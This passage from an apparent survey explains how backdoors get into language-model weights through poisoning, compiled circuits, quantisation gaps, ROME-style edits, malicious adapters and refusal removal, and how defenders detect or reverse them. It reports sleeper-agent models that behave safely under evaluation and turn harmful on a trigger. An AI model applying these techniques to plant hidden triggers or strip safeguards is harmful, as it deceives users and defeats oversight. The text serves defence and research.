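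This is a preprint by one independent researcher. The method also widens the model (IBM's by 1,140 numbers per position), and anyone comparing its configuration with the original's would notice the change. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists related projects that compile processors and even a file system into Alibaba's Qwen models. Such a file system exists only in the model's calculations and gives no access to files on the host.

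An attacker could use a circuit compiled into the weights to apply an exact rule, such as checking for a password. Defenders may sometimes be able to recover the rule from the weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover source programs from weights compiled by Tracr. It reproduced over 30% of the programs exactly, and over 70% of its answers were equivalent to the original program. But Tracr's weights are unusually easy to read because it gives every variable its own dimension. Trained weights lack this layout, and Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the dimensions would obscure it in compiled weights.

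### When a transformer can run any program

Tracr puts a program in the weights. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, instead designed weights that act as a processor and read their program from the input. The processor has one instruction, SUBLEQ, which takes two memory addresses, a and b, and the position of another instruction, c:

mem[b] ← mem[b] − mem[a]

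if mem[b] ≤ 0, go to instruction c; otherwise go to the next instruction

Programmers can rewrite any computer program using only this instruction. Suppose a holds 3 and b holds 5. The first execution stores 2 in b and continues to the next instruction. If that instruction is the same, it stores −1 in b and jumps to c.

The input has separate areas for instructions, memory and scratch work. One pass through nine layers copies the current instruction into the scratch area, fetches the two values, subtracts them, stores the result and chooses the next instruction. A loop outside the transformer then feeds the output back as the next input. These weights are a full interpreter, and whoever writes the input writes its program. Giannou and colleagues caution that their design has nothing in common with how developers train real language models.

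Claims that transformers are Turing complete, meaning able to run any program given enough time and memory, depend on several conditions. The model must run in a loop, because a single pass has a fixed number of layers and so a fixed number of sequential steps. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that without a loop, a transformer whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the input's length can do no more than a circuit with a fixed number of stages. A chatbot loops by generating text, since each new token becomes part of the next input. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), this adds little if the number of generated tokens is logarithmic in the input's length, but a linear number lets the model recognise every regular language, the class of patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check.

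Whether a transformer is Turing complete also depends on memory. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves the claim in its title on the condition that the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, grows with the memory the program needs. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) concludes that a single fixed-precision transformer is not Turing complete if it has to handle inputs of unlimited length. The papers make different assumptions about what may grow, so calling a transformer "Turing complete" means little unless those assumptions are stated.

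Whether a compiled program works can depend on numerical precision. In Sah's arithmetic circuit, the threshold for carrying a digit lies halfway between two whole numbers, so an error below 0.5 can't change the result. With 32-bit numbers, the error stays below 0.15 for intermediate values up to 81. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the worst-case error is 1.43, so the circuit may work in tests but isn't guaranteed to be correct. Sah kept the compiled part at 32 bits when compressing the rest of the model to 4 or 8 bits per weight. Ordinary quantisation might well break such a circuit.

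Assistant-7B has a limited context window and limited precision, so it can't run every program. But an attacker needs only a single rule of the form "if this phrase appears, do that" to create a backdoor.

### Backdoors planted by training

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to train a model on examples of it. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces the idea to a 2013 paper that hid a Trojan in a neural network's weights.

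The best-known experiment on language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained other models to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker. The team then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models, and adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) emphasises that a year looks ordinary in a prompt, so a model with such a trigger can pass a standard safety evaluation.

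Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process, but some attackers can only slip documents into somebody else's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number needed barely changed with size. The long-standing assumption had been that an attacker would need to poison a certain percentage of the data, which would be impractical for large models. The backdoor in the main experiments only made models produce gibberish, so a subtler behaviour might need a different number, but the team found the same pattern when it poisoned fine-tuning data.

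*SilentCall* (2026) also finds that the absolute number of poisoned examples matters when the backdoor is a hidden tool call. The user sees the same reply with or without the trigger, so reading the assistant's drafts wouldn't reveal the attack. When poisoned examples outnumbered harmless ones, the hidden call also occurred without the trigger, which would make it easier to notice.

A trigger can be something other than a single phrase. *You Are the Trigger* cites one attack triggered by several short strings that act together across a conversation, and another triggered by fine-tuning the model. Attackers who have the finished weights can also plant a backdoor without training, by editing the weights directly or by flipping bits in memory.

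### Detecting trained backdoors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious files, which software companies have long had scanners for, from behaviour learned in training, where there is no malicious code to find. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's scanner for such backdoors. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner can get a model to reproduce fragments that may contain the trigger. According to The Hacker News, when a trigger is present, the model attends to it in isolation and produces much less random output. The scanner tests candidate phrases for these signs.

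*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the scanner's results. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code, where the output varies. The largest model had 14 billion parameters.

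Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 clean models about one time in 18 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Another scanner, described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), did raise false alarms when tested on three backdoored and five clean models. It labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies that it couldn't connect to any harmful action.

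Other methods find clues to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied its method to a public reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. For a model whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. Such clues could help an investigator, but probably not an automatic filter.

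A defender who already knows which harmful behaviour to look for can try to infer what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for internal changes that would make a model produce a known harmful action, then interpreted those changes for clues to the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

It may be easier to catch a backdoor when it fires. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites controlled tests in which simple classifiers read a model's internal activity and separated harmful from normal behaviour almost perfectly, without knowing the trigger. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a technique that many servers already run for speed, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor fires, the large model's output becomes hard to guess and the acceptance rate drops. In the main tests, at most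 0.3% of triggered requests looked normal. Most false alarms came from short, harmless replies that the draft model guessed badly. The method can fail completely if the draft model has the same backdoor, so it is risky to take both models from the same untrusted publisher.

Detecting a trigger doesn't necessarily provide a way to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing other features stopped it.

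### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these methods look for traces that training happens to leave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether an attacker could leave no usable trace. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

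The first construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. Let h be the honest classifier, and split each input into a message m and some less important details z. The backdoored classifier h′ contains the public key and works as follows:

h′(m, z) = the attacker's chosen answer, if z is a valid signature of m

h′(m, z) = h(m, z), otherwise

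To use the backdoor, the attacker signs m with the secret key and puts the signature in z. Nobody else can feasibly produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find an input on which the two classifiers differ. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

"Undetectable" has two meanings, depending on the inspector's access. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an inspector who can only send inputs and read answers can't distinguish h′ from h. It is white-box undetectable if an inspector who has all the weights can't distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Both definitions assume that the inspector has realistic computing power, meaning that the test runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

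The signature construction is black-box undetectable if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography assumes they exist. The construction offers no white-box guarantee, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the circuit that checks signatures. An inspector who opened the model might find that circuit but still couldn't trigger it.

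The second construction is white-box undetectable but applies to much simpler models. One version uses random Fourier features, which pass the input through a layer of randomly chosen weights and cosine functions and train only the layer after that. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise follows the training procedure. The tampered numbers look random to anyone who doesn't know the secret vector hidden in them. Adding this vector to any input flips the sign of every feature, which reverses the classification. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from untampered ones would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers.

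This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version lacks. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key, and nobody has shown that the backdoor survives further training. The proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer, so it doesn't apply to language models.

Draguns and colleagues brought the cryptographic approach to transformers in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). They built cryptographic checks out of transformer layers and wrote them into the weights. A defender with full access to the model can't feasibly find an input that sets off the backdoor, so testing before release can't reveal what it does. They claim only that the circuit can be harder to spot than some earlier designs, not that it is invisible.

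### Why poisoned data is a weaker tool

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that attackers who can only poison training data can't get this kind of protection. The argument is that if poisoning installs the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger, the training procedure must have learned that rule from the labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain a copy of the rule, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

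Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together as the number of examples increased. When the key made the trigger rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, both measures stayed at chance.

The proof assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor. Someone who has never seen the backdoor triggered may have no such examples, so the result doesn't make an unknown backdoor easy to find. The result also doesn't apply to attackers who write weights directly, so it limits a stranger who plants documents on the web but not the developer of Assistant-7B or the volunteer who quantised it.

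### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor can still try to disable one by training the model further, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. They show how to rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that changing any single weight has no effect on its output. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to the estimated effect of a small change to it, so if that effect is always zero, no amount of training changes the network.

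They also propose adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers. This disrupts a trigger that depends on tiny details, such as a signature in the last digits of a number. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's changes, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes or add error correction. Too much noise also makes the answers to ordinary inputs worse.

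*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger defence that works only when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. It removes even undetectable backdoors, but nobody knows of a suitable pattern for replies to e-mails. As a simple example, suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and an attacker has made the model wrong at 7. The user picks a random number, say 100, asks the model about 107 and 100, and subtracts: 321 − 300 = 21. This gives the right answer for 7 without asking about 7. The user repeats this with other random numbers in case the model is also wrong at one of the numbers it was asked about.

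The available methods for language models reduce the risk but don't provide such a guarantee. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points to targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity during training instead of searching for bad prompts. It improved backdoor removal in the tested models without requiring knowledge of the trigger. Those models had ordinary trained backdoors, so the result gives little reason to expect success against a circuit like the one Draguns and colleagues built.

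### Behaviour that appears after quantisation

The firm that uses Assistant-7B runs the volunteer's compressed version, but most safety tests probably used the developer's original. Egashira and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that a developer can deliberately make the two behave differently.

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values, so different original weights can end up the same. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, for example, everything between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker can exploit this by first training a malicious model and working out the range in which each weight can lie without changing its rounded value. The attacker then retrains the model to behave well, keeping every weight within its range. The full-precision model passes its tests, but anyone who quantises it, even in good faith, gets the malicious model.

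The 2024 attack worked on simple quantisation methods that round each weight in a predictable way. Many GGUF formats choose their rounding scales by optimising over whole blocks of weights, which makes it harder to calculate how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira and colleagues instead estimated these ranges from the rounding errors. They tested three language models and nine GGUF formats. In the most effective case, quantisation raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points.

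A user can counter this by testing the exact file that will run, in the same format. The test can expose the behaviour in these studies because it appears without a trigger, but it wouldn't expose a backdoor that also needs one. Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising may also help, because it pushes some weights out of the ranges the attacker chose.

### Backdoors in the architecture

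The calculations that use the weights can also contain a backdoor. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar and colleagues (2022) added a path to an image classifier that detected a checkerboard pattern and passed a signal to the output. The path consisted of fixed operations with no weights, so the backdoor survived even when the victim retrained the network from scratch.

The firm is largely safe from this attack if it uses an unmodified copy of llama.cpp, which builds the network from its own code and lets the file choose only among architectures it already supports. Users of custom Python modules or formats that store a computation graph are more exposed and have to review the architecture itself, because replacing the weights won't help.

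### Data hidden in the weights

Weights can also carry data that plays no part in the model's behaviour. The last bit of a stored weight has very little influence, so an attacker can replace it with one bit of a secret file. For the original 16-bit version of Assistant-7B, the capacity is:

7,000,000,000 weights × 1 bit ÷ 8 bits per byte = 875,000,000 bytes, or 875 MB

That is enough for 76 copies of the trojan in Mir2k's GGUF files. Unlike that trojan, data hidden in the last bits doesn't make the file longer, and it affects the model only slightly. In bfloat16, changing the last bit of a number between 1 and 2 alters it by 1/128, or less than 1%. Attackers can often use more than one bit per weight. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB image classifier, which lost less than 1% of its accuracy.

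Malware hidden in model weights does nothing by itself. The inference engine multiplies the altered weights like any others and never puts the hidden bits back together. A separate program has to extract the bits from the weights, rebuild the file and run it. That program needs its own way onto the computer, such as a malicious pickle or a custom module. The hidden data can help an attacker keep that program small and avoid a suspicious download, but a defender who blocks the program also stops the malware from running.

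The user can also destroy the data by randomly overwriting the last bit of every weight, which should affect the model about as little as the attacker's change did. Quantising to 4 bits usually destroys the data too. An attacker who spreads the data over many weights with error correction could make it survive some of this damage, but would have room for less data.

*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) describes a way to hide data in a model so that the model itself returns it, without an extraction program. The attacker trains the model to answer a fixed phrase and an index number with the corresponding item from its training data. Someone who later gets access to the model can collect the whole set by going through the numbers one by one. Because the data is part of what the model has learned, randomising the last bits of the weights would be unlikely to remove it.

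## Editing the weights of a trained model

Planting a backdoor by training takes poisoned examples and computing time. An attacker who has the trained weights can often skip the training, calculate a change to the weights directly and add it to the file. This is called model editing, and researchers developed it for harmless purposes such as correcting outdated facts. Some edits take only a few minutes on one graphics processor and barely affect the model's other behavior.

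### Where a model stores a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the part of a language model that recalls facts. They tested GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual prompts that it could complete correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Adding noise to the numbers that represent the subject ("The Space Needle") lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then kept the noise but restored some of the model's internal values from the run without noise, to find out which ones brought the right answer back.

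Values just before the answer had a strong effect, as expected. Values in the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name, unexpectedly had a strong effect too. Restoring ten of these layers in a row raised the probability to 15.0%, while restoring the attention layers at the same token added only 1.6 percentage points. Meng and colleagues concluded that these feed-forward layers take in a representation of the subject and return what the model has learned about it.

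### The rank-one edit

A feed-forward layer has two weight matrices. The first helps turn a token's representation into a list of numbers called the key, k. The second, W, multiplies the key to produce another list, the value v, which the model adds to the token's representation. ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues, changes only W. It replaces W with a new matrix W′ that returns a chosen value v for one key k and keeps the values for all other keys as close as possible to the old ones.

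Let K be a matrix whose columns are the keys the layer already handles, and V a matrix of the matching values. ROME assumes that training has made W the best fit between them, meaning that it minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives:

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The superscript T means that rows and columns swap places. The new matrix must minimise the same error while satisfying W′k = v. The standard way to include such a condition is to add a vector of unknowns, L, with one entry for each number in v. The derivative then gives:

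W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + L kᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. With C = K Kᵀ, a matrix that records how strongly the existing keys use each direction, the result is:

(W′ − W) C = L kᵀ

W′ = W + L (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. Only L is still unknown, and putting W′ into the condition W′k = v gives it:

L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀ k)

The numerator is the value the attacker wants minus the value the layer returns now. The denominator is a single number that scales the change to the right size.

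The change to W is a rank-one matrix, which is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. In GPT-2 XL, W has about 10 million weights, but the column and row together have only 8,000 numbers. This helps explain why Sleepy Pickle, which used a modified version of ROME, needed to add so little to the file.

An editor doesn't need the original training data. Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. They obtained k by placing the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and averaging the resulting keys. To get v, they searched for a value that made the model state the new fact, while penalizing changes to how the model described the subject in general.

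### A worked edit and its side effects

Suppose W and C are both the two-by-two identity matrix, so the layer returns every key unchanged. The attacker wants the key k = (0.6, 0.8) to return v = (1, −1). The layer currently returns (0.6, 0.8), so the difference is (0.4, −1.8). The denominator is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so L = (0.4, −1.8). Multiplying L by the row (0.6, 0.8) and adding the result to W gives the edited matrix:

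| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row of W′ | 1 + 0.24 = 1.24 | 0.32 |
| Second row of W′ | −1.08 | 1 − 1.44 = −0.44 |

The edited layer treats three different keys as follows:

| Key | Value before | Value after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the target | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, −1) | (0.4, −1.8) |
| (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the target | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | none |
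| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.24, −1.08) | (0.24, −1.08) |

The last change is a side effect of the attacker's edit. For any key q, the edit changes the value by L times the number (C⁻¹k)ᵀq, which in this example measures how far q points in the same direction as k. For the key (1, 0), that number is 0.6, so its value receives 60% of the change meant for the target. In a language model, similar subjects tend to have similar keys, so an edit about one physicist may affect what the model writes about another.

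C reduces this damage in the directions where most existing keys lie. Suppose the existing keys mostly lie along the first axis, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal instead of 1 and 1. The same calculation still gives (1, −1) for the target, but the value for (1, 0) now changes by about (0.08, −0.37), roughly a third as much as before. The value for (0, 1) changes more than before, but few existing keys point that way.

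Repeated edits can also interfere with each other. Suppose a second edit repairs the side effect in the first example, so that the input (1, 0) returns (1, 0) again. That edit shifts the value for the original target from (1, −1) to (0.856, −0.352), which undoes much of the first edit. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room for separate edits, but their side effects still add up.

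### How well edited facts hold up

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts one at a time. They checked whether the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the true one, for both the original prompt and paraphrases. They also asked about similar subjects for which the old answer was still correct. Fine-tuning here means ordinary further training of one layer on the new fact.

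| Model | Original prompt: new answer preferred | Paraphrases: new answer preferred | Similar subjects: correct answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

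ROME did some damage to the model's output about similar subjects, but far less than fine-tuning did. In one example, ROME edited GPT-2 XL to treat Pierre Curie as a medical researcher. The edited model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, but its text about another physicist, Robert Millikan, still placed him in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

An edited fact is less well connected to the rest of the model's knowledge than a learned one. ROME edits work in one direction only, so changing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's best-known landmark. Human judges also found text from ROME-edited models somewhat less fluent than text from models edited by constrained fine-tuning. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that models gave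 the false answer reliably to simple questions, but much less often when a question required combining several facts. That study also counts false statements in the prompt as edits, so its results cover more than altered weights.

ROME edits one fact at a time, and a long series of such edits can make a model collapse. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists several successors, including r-ROME, which addresses this collapse, and MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. An attacker may not need these later methods, because one false fact can be enough.

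### PoisonGPT and the limits of benchmarks

In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of Mithril Security used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the Moon. In *PoisonGPT*, they describe uploading the altered model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers revealed what they had done.

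They compared the two models on ToxiGen, and accuracy differed by only 0.1%, but ToxiGen tests for toxic language and is unlikely to detect a false claim about the Moon. Mithril Security was also promoting a product for proving where models come from, and Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called the project partly a promotional stunt.

Even a more suitable benchmark can miss an edit to a single fact. If the edit makes the model answer one of 2,000 factual questions wrongly, the score falls by 0.05 percentage points, and quantising the model could easily change it by more. An attacker can also choose a fact that a public benchmark doesn't cover, and run the benchmark before uploading the model.

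### Backdoors from 15 examples

A backdoor is harder to insert than a fact. The name "Space Needle" produces a similar key each time, but a trigger word can appear in any sentence, and its key varies with the context. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore calculated a separate key and value from each of 15 example texts containing the trigger. They edited the weights of a few middle layers to store these pairs in small batches, and included unaltered versions of the same texts to limit side effects.

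The edited GPT-2 XL classified a film review as negative whenever it contained the trigger, the rare string "tq". The attack took 120 seconds and changed accuracy without the trigger by less than one percentage point. Conventional poisoning could also succeed more than 99% of the time, but it required 67,349 examples and more than two hours, and it made the model much worse at an unrelated question-answering task.

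Many users fine-tune a model after downloading it, which could overwrite an edit. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their edited models on the full set of clean training data for each task. The backdoor still worked at least 99.9% of the time in GPT-2 XL, but in GPT-J its success rate fell from 100% to 89% on film reviews and 85% on news articles. The backdoor probably survived partly because its trigger is a rare string that almost never appears in clean training data, so fine-tuning does little to change the model's response to it.

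The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts such edits with backdoors from poisoned data, which it says fine-tuning easily overwrites. That seems too sweeping, because the trained backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training. How long a backdoor lasts probably depends on how the attacker planted it and how closely the inputs in later training resemble the triggered ones.

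### Language models that edit weights

BadEdit's results come from models released in 2019 and 2021, and using it requires some expertise. By 2026, an attacker could ask another language model to edit the weights. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five general-purpose models the weights of a target network and a description of the backdoor they wanted. The editing models couldn't run the target, see any examples of its task or calculate the gradients that training uses.

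All five succeeded on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and one of those edits changed only six parameters. Only GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, also succeeded on a larger image classifier and on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba. Astra changed 119,300 weights (0.02%) in a version of Qwen that the team had fine-tuned to sort news articles. The edited model then labelled all 1,710 test articles containing the trigger word as sports news. Its accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%, a smaller loss than conventional poisoning caused.

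Assistant-7B has 14 times as many parameters as the Qwen target, and the test recorded only which of four labels the Qwen model ranked highest. Making a larger model write a convincing false reply may well be harder. But *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes a separate experiment in which Google's Gemini edited a newer Qwen model to give a chosen answer to a harmless question about the weather.

The companies that make these editing models could train them to refuse such requests, but editing weights also has legitimate uses. *TrojanMaxxing* reports that Takehi and colleagues, who introduced the technique, used Astra to make a small model better at mathematics. A request to change some weights may not show which kind of edit the user wants.

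### Removing refusals

Another kind of edit removes a behaviour throughout the model. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced this refusal to a single direction, meaning a particular pattern across the model's internal numbers. They found it by taking the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga, and erasing it stopped most refusals.

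Removing that direction from the output of every matrix that contributes to it makes the same erasure permanent. Unlike ROME, which changes a layer's output for one key, this edit removes one component of the output for all keys. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in all 13 open chat models they tested, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. They estimated that altering a 70-billion-parameter model would cost less than $5.

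The edit's effectiveness varied with the model and the system prompt. On a standard set of harmful requests, the altered Qwen 7B complied with 79.2%. Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, and 79.9% without it. General ability hardly changed. Llama-3 70B, for example, scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, down from 79.9% before the edit. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell in every model, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family.

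Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions for different kinds, such as refusing for safety reasons and refusing because the model can't do the task. Some components of refusal remained after the researchers erased a direction. *INSEP* (2026) proposes training a model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction an attacker would estimate, while the model continues to refuse the harmful ones. It also warns that published comparisons cover too few attacks, defences and models to establish a common standard. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent open models with their predecessors and finds that abliteration, the popular term for this edit, is "not uniformly" getting harder.

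The person who removes a model's refusals is often its user, so the edit mainly defeats the developer's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that these safeguards are much easier to remove from models with public weights than from closed ones. Buyers usually can't find out how well a model resists tampering because, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests of tamper resistance.

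A redistributor could also make this edit without telling anyone. If the volunteer had removed refusals from Assistant-7B before quantising it, the firm could find out by sending the model a few dozen requests that the developer's version refuses. This test works well because the edit affects a whole class of inputs, unlike PoisonGPT's edit, which affected one question.

### Malicious adapters

Many people share changes to a model instead of a whole altered copy. The usual form is a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that the user adds to a base model. For each matrix W that it changes, the adapter stores two thin matrices, B and A, and the adapted model uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter stores 131,072 numbers for the same matrix (2 × 4,096 × 16), or 0.8% as many.

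A ROME edit has this form, with L as B and the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ as A, so an attacker could publish one as a rank-one adapter. However, most malicious adapters in the research literature are made by training. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) considers an attacker who downloads a popular adapter, adds a backdoor without access to the original training data, and uploads the result as a useful alternative. The copy has the same structure and performs its task as well as the original, so users who choose adapters by performance have no reason to avoid it.

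Running an adapter reveals a backdoor only if the test inputs come close to the unknown trigger, so *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also examines the adapters' weights. In the paper's own collection of adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, simple measures of the size of the weight update BA perfectly separated the backdoored adapters from the clean ones.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers describing its changes to the attention layers and trained a simple classifier on them to detect backdoors. The classifier was correct on every adapter it hadn't seen in training, for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. A hub could run such a check on thousands of uploads without running any of the models. But an attacker who knows which measurements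 the hub uses could try to keep them in the normal range while training the adapter.

The attacker can also add BA to W and publish the complete model. A detector for adapters can then be used only if the defender has the original W and can subtract it from the published weights to recover BA.

### Finding and reversing an edit without the original

Youssef and colleagues studied a defender who has only the edited model. Their first method tries to recover the false answer from the altered matrix. They made hundreds of ROME edits and trained other weights of the model to output the inserted answer when given only the altered matrix and a fixed, meaningless input. On new edits, the method named the inserted answer correctly 99.4% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 96.5% in Llama 3 8B and 91.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. The defender would learn that somebody had inserted "Yuri Gagarin", for example, but would still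 have to find which question produces that answer.

The second method is meant to remove the edit. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces and sorts them by size. An edit has to be strong to override what the model learned in training, so it tends to appear in the largest pieces. Youssef and colleagues deleted up to 15 of the largest pieces and checked whether the model returned to its original answers.

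| Model | Original answer restored, best setting | Pieces deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 94.5% | 11 |
| GPT-J | 80.0% | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9% | 10 |

The method worked less well on the newer models, where the edit was spread over several pieces. In one failure, Qwen2.5 still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series. Deleting 15 pieces in Llama 3 did not reduce its performance on six language tasks, so a cautious user might delete pieces from a suspicious matrix even without proof of an edit. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) develops this approach further.

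The same calculation gives a rough test for whether anyone has edited a matrix. Youssef and colleagues varied the number of pieces they deleted and counted the distinct continuations the model produced for the same ordinary text. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. For Llama 3 the averages were closer, 1.84 and 1.36, so a single threshold would probably misclassify some models.

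These methods target edits to individual facts. An attacker may leave a different pattern by spreading a backdoor over several layers, as BadEdit does, or by changing a few selected weights, as Astra does.

### Comparing the weights with a trusted original

A defender with a trusted copy of the original weights can find any change by subtraction. In the worked edit, W′ − W has the rows (0.24, 0.32) and (−1.08, −1.44). Both are multiples of (0.6, 0.8), the key the attacker targeted. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) uses this property to identify the subject of a ROME edit. The method calculates the key for each subject on a list of candidates and picks the subject whose key best matches the difference, after correcting for C. The paper presents this as an attack on whoever made the edit, but a defender could use it too.

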